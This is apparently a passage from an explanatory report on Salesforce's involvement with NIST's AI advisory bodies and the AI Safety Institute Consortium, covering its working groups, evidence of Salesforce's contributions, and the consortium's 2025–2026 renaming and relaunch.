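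This is a good answer to the charge that Salesforce could have dictated the text. It is less convincing on industry's general influence, because companies and trade associations can afford to send people to every workshop and comment on every draft. Making the AI RMF voluntary doesn't remove the problem, since companies often prefer voluntary guidance to law, and NAIAC's call for wider use of the framework could give it more force.

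Baxter was also linked to NAIAC through EqualAI, a non-profit whose board she joined in July 2022. Its president and chief executive at the time, Miriam Vogel, also chaired NAIAC, on which Paula Goldman served. EqualAI mentioned Vogel's NAIAC role when it publicly announced Baxter's appointment. The overlap shows how closely connected the people in this field were, but it is not evidence that Salesforce influenced the committee through Vogel.

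## What did Salesforce do in the AI Safety Institute Consortium?

Salesforce was among the first members of AISIC in February 2024 and later said it was taking part in working groups. Neither the company's statements nor NIST's published accounts of the consortium link Salesforce to a particular group or document. Salesforce was still on the member list in October 2026, after the consortium had changed its name and goals.

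### How the consortium began

Executive Order 14110 gave NIST several large tasks with short deadlines, including a companion to the AI RMF for generative AI, guidance on watermarking and authenticating AI-generated content, and benchmarks and test environments for evaluating what AI systems can do. NIST (2023) planned to "rely heavily on engagement with industry and relevant stakeholders" to carry them out. The US government announced the AI Safety Institute at the UK's AI Safety Summit on 1 November 2023, and NIST called for consortium members the next day.

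NIST already ran biotechnology consortia, including Genome in a Bottle, which characterises human genomes that serve as benchmarks. In *A USAISI Workshop*, Tabassi and Taylor presented it to prospective AISIC members as an example of companies and government solving a shared problem, which for AI was measurement, before companies compete on products.

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the first 200 or so members on 8 February 2024, and officials called them the largest collection of AI test and evaluation teams to date, according to Mission Critical (2024). Salesforce is on NIST's first member list, alongside:

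- developers of the most advanced models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta
- other makers of business software, such as Microsoft, IBM and Workday
- banks, hospitals, drug companies and manufacturers, including JPMorgan Chase, the Cleveland Clinic, Pfizer and Deere
- universities and research institutes
- civil society groups, such as the Electronic Privacy Information Center and UnidosUS
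- public bodies, including the New York Public Library and the state of Kansas's IT office

The list also includes EqualAI, whose board Baxter had joined, and Data & Society, Janet Haven's institute. Membership grew to more than 280 organisations by June 2024 and more than 290 by December.

### The five working groups

The consortium worked in five groups. The tasks below come from the executive order and the plans NIST staff presented to prospective members.

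| Working group | Planned work |
|---|---|
| Risk management for generative AI | Apply the AI RMF to systems that produce text, images and other content |
| Synthetic content | Find ways to authenticate, detect and label AI-generated material, including deepfakes |
| Capability evaluations | Write guidance and benchmarks for finding out what a system can do, especially anything harmful |
| Red-teaming | Develop methods and skills for trying to make a system misbehave |
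| Safety and security | Develop secure ways to build generative AI, including models that someone could put to dangerous use |

NIST staff initially proposed a group on society and technology, which would have covered standards and putting the AI RMF into practice, but it did not become one of the five working groups. It would probably have been the best fit for Salesforce's ethics staff, since Baxter's work at NIST was about making the framework practical.

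Tabassi (2024), in *AI Innovation Lab*, told a NIST advisory committee that the groups "sustain, scale, and implement" parts of the executive order. The documents NIST issued under the order cover many of the groups' topics. NIST (2025) lists final reports on generative AI, secure software and AI standards, a first public draft on managing the risk that people misuse powerful models, and a November 2024 final report on synthetic content.

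The consortium's influence on these texts is harder to judge. NIST released drafts on generative AI, secure software, synthetic content and standards in April 2024, less than three months after announcing the members. That left the consortium little time to influence the first drafts, though members could still have affected the final versions. NIST had also been running a separate public working group on generative AI since June 2023.

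The clearest record of the groups' own work comes from December 2024, when members met in person for the first time, at the University of Maryland. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting* (2024), they presented three pieces of work:

- Findings on a voluntary template with which organisations could report how they manage the risks of generative AI. It was based on NIST's Generative AI Profile.
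- Ways to improve tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. These covered what the model can do, who might misuse it and how, and how to evaluate it.
- An assessment of the difficulties in protecting models against deliberate misuse, including models that companies offer as an online service.

The template is the strongest link between the consortium and a specific NIST publication, but it came after the profile, as a tool for applying it. NIST did not name any individual members in its account of the meeting.

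### What Salesforce promised and what it reported

In its February 2024 announcement, Salesforce said it looked forward to "participating in working groups, hosting convenings, and lending the Consortium our expertise". This list closely follows NIST's call for members, though Salesforce did not mention the models, data or infrastructure that NIST had also asked for.

In a later, undated statement on its work with outside bodies, Salesforce says in the present tense that it contributes time and knowledge "by participating in working groups" and by offering its expertise in building and deploying AI. The statement omits the earlier offer to host meetings. Salesforce may never have hosted one, or the writer may simply have left it out.

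The later statement is better evidence than the earlier one because it describes something Salesforce was doing. But it comes from Salesforce alone, and it does not mention any working group, representative, meeting or document. NIST's published accounts do not supply these details or show what Salesforce itself contributed.

Other members were more specific about their contributions. White, Malaika and colleagues, writing for the Linux Foundation's AI branch, reported that people from its generative AI community had joined all five groups. The Fast Mode reported that Nvidia planned to contribute computing resources and its own open-source safety tools. Outsiders can check these statements, though neither proves that the work was useful.

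NIST should know who took part for Salesforce, because its current rules require a member's research agreement to name everyone who contributes, even informally. The public member list names only organisations.

### What could a maker of business software add?

The following is reasoning from the kind of business Salesforce runs, and is not evidence of what it told the consortium.

The developer of a frontier model knows how it trained the model and what the model can do in general, but a company like Salesforce sees what happens when a business connects the model to its customer records and lets employees act on the results. Many of the risks appear only then. A model that does well in a laboratory may still show a salesperson records they aren't allowed to see, or write a false promise into an email that the customer then relies on. Whether anyone catches the mistake depends on who has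 to approve the email and how busy they are.

This knowledge would have been most useful to the group on risk management for generative AI. For example, someone who sells to thousands of businesses could say whether an ordinary company would be able to fill in a reporting template. The knowledge would have been much less useful for tests of chemical and biological misuse, which a frontier developer or a specialist laboratory knows more about.

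Other members also had such experience. Workday makes business applications too, Microsoft sells both models and business software, and the banks and hospitals could speak as users of AI. Without Salesforce, the consortium would have lost one company's experience, but other members could still have offered this point of view.

### Was membership cheap publicity?

A sceptic could say that joining such a large group was an easy way to look responsible. Salesforce could announce its selection by NIST before doing any work, and with more than 200 members, few outsiders would notice if one of them did very little. This is harder to judge because NIST published so little about the consortium. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* said in 2026 that it had been unclear what the group was doing, and that NIST had not shared records of its meetings, goals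 or accomplishments. That is slightly overstated, because NIST did publish a short summary of the December 2024 meeting. But the summary credits nobody, although NIST had promised that the work would be open and transparent.

NIST wanted a large group from the start. Jacob Taylor, the NIST adviser who presented the plan, said that participation was "open to all organizations interested in AI safety" that could contribute. Bruce Reed, the White House deputy chief of staff, wanted government, companies and universities "rowing in the same direction". There is also a practical case for a large group, since a testing method designed only by frontier developers might not suit a hospital or a small software company.

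The reply explains why NIST admitted so many organisations, but it doesn't show that any particular one did useful work. Membership did require some commitment, because each organisation had to sign a research agreement. Salesforce's announcement is therefore good evidence that the company wanted to take part, but it does little to show that the company made a difference.

### What changed in 2025

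President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 soon after he took office in January 2025. The order was the basis for the five groups' tasks, but most of NIST's deadlines under it had already passed, and the last one on Tabassi's list was 26 January. Fortune (2025) pointed out that the rescission did not abolish the institute, but in February it considered the institute "effectively done for" after reports that the administration was about to dismiss up to 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 staff. The institute survived with a different purpose.

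In early March, NIST sent consortium members a revised research agreement. Biometric Update reported that in it NIST told scientists working with the institute to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives. Smith (2025), drawing on a Wired report, wrote in *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science* that NIST instead cut the three terms from the list of skills it expected of members and told them to prioritize "reducing ideological bias". Dropping a skill from a list is a milder step than forbidding an objective, and it is unclear from the two accounts which description is more accurate.

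NIST's invitations to members support the account of the skills list. In 2023, NIST asked for expertise in responsible AI, in how people and AI work together, and in methods for studying technology and society jointly. All three are missing from its October 2026 list. The change affected Salesforce more than it would have affected a chip maker, because Salesforce had presented its Office of Ethical and Humane Use as one of its qualifications for joining.

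On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from its name. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) called the new body "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". CAISI stayed inside NIST and was to be the industry's main point of contact in the government for testing commercial AI systems and for joint research on them (NIST (2025)). A company like Salesforce could still take its views on testing to CAISI.

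### The consortium and Salesforce in 2026

The consortium kept its old name for almost another year, until NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium on 29 May 2026. NIST also gave it the aims of AI measurement, innovation and adoption, including wider use of American AI. These changes followed a recommendation in the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan. In its *AI Consortium FAQs*, NIST said it expected activities to "resume in earnest" in August, which implies that little had been happening.

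Six task groups replaced the five working groups. They cover:

- early drafts of standards for testing AI systems
- tools for judging risks in NIST's ARIA programme
- open questions in the science of evaluation
- weaknesses of large language models, such as false statements and leaks of sensitive information, in a project with the intelligence agencies' research arm
- standard templates for documenting data, models and systems
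- chemical and biological security, a group that NIST restarted from the old consortium

Some of the earlier work therefore continued under the new aims. The vocabulary changed again in September 2026, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). NIST's invitation to prospective members now describes a measurement science for "super intelligence". The term usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, but here it is mostly a new label for the same technology.

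"Salesforce, Inc." appears on NIST's member list as updated on 20 October 2026. The list has about 190 entries, although in March NIST (2026) counted more than 290 organisations under the consortium's agreement. It omits Data & Society, EqualAI and Hugging Face, which were on the first list, and adds Boeing, Lockheed Martin and SpaceXAI. Existing members had to sign an amendment to stay in the relaunched consortium, so NIST may have removed those that did not sign. If so, Salesforce has probably signed, but NIST does not explain how it compiled the list.

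The amendment also makes it harder for members to use the consortium for publicity. They may describe their membership only in a fixed paragraph, which states that NIST "does not endorse any product or service used". They can repost NIST's announcements, but must send the agency any opinion article for clearance before publishing it. If Salesforce has signed the amendment, it can no longer freely advertise its membership or tell the public which task group it has joined.
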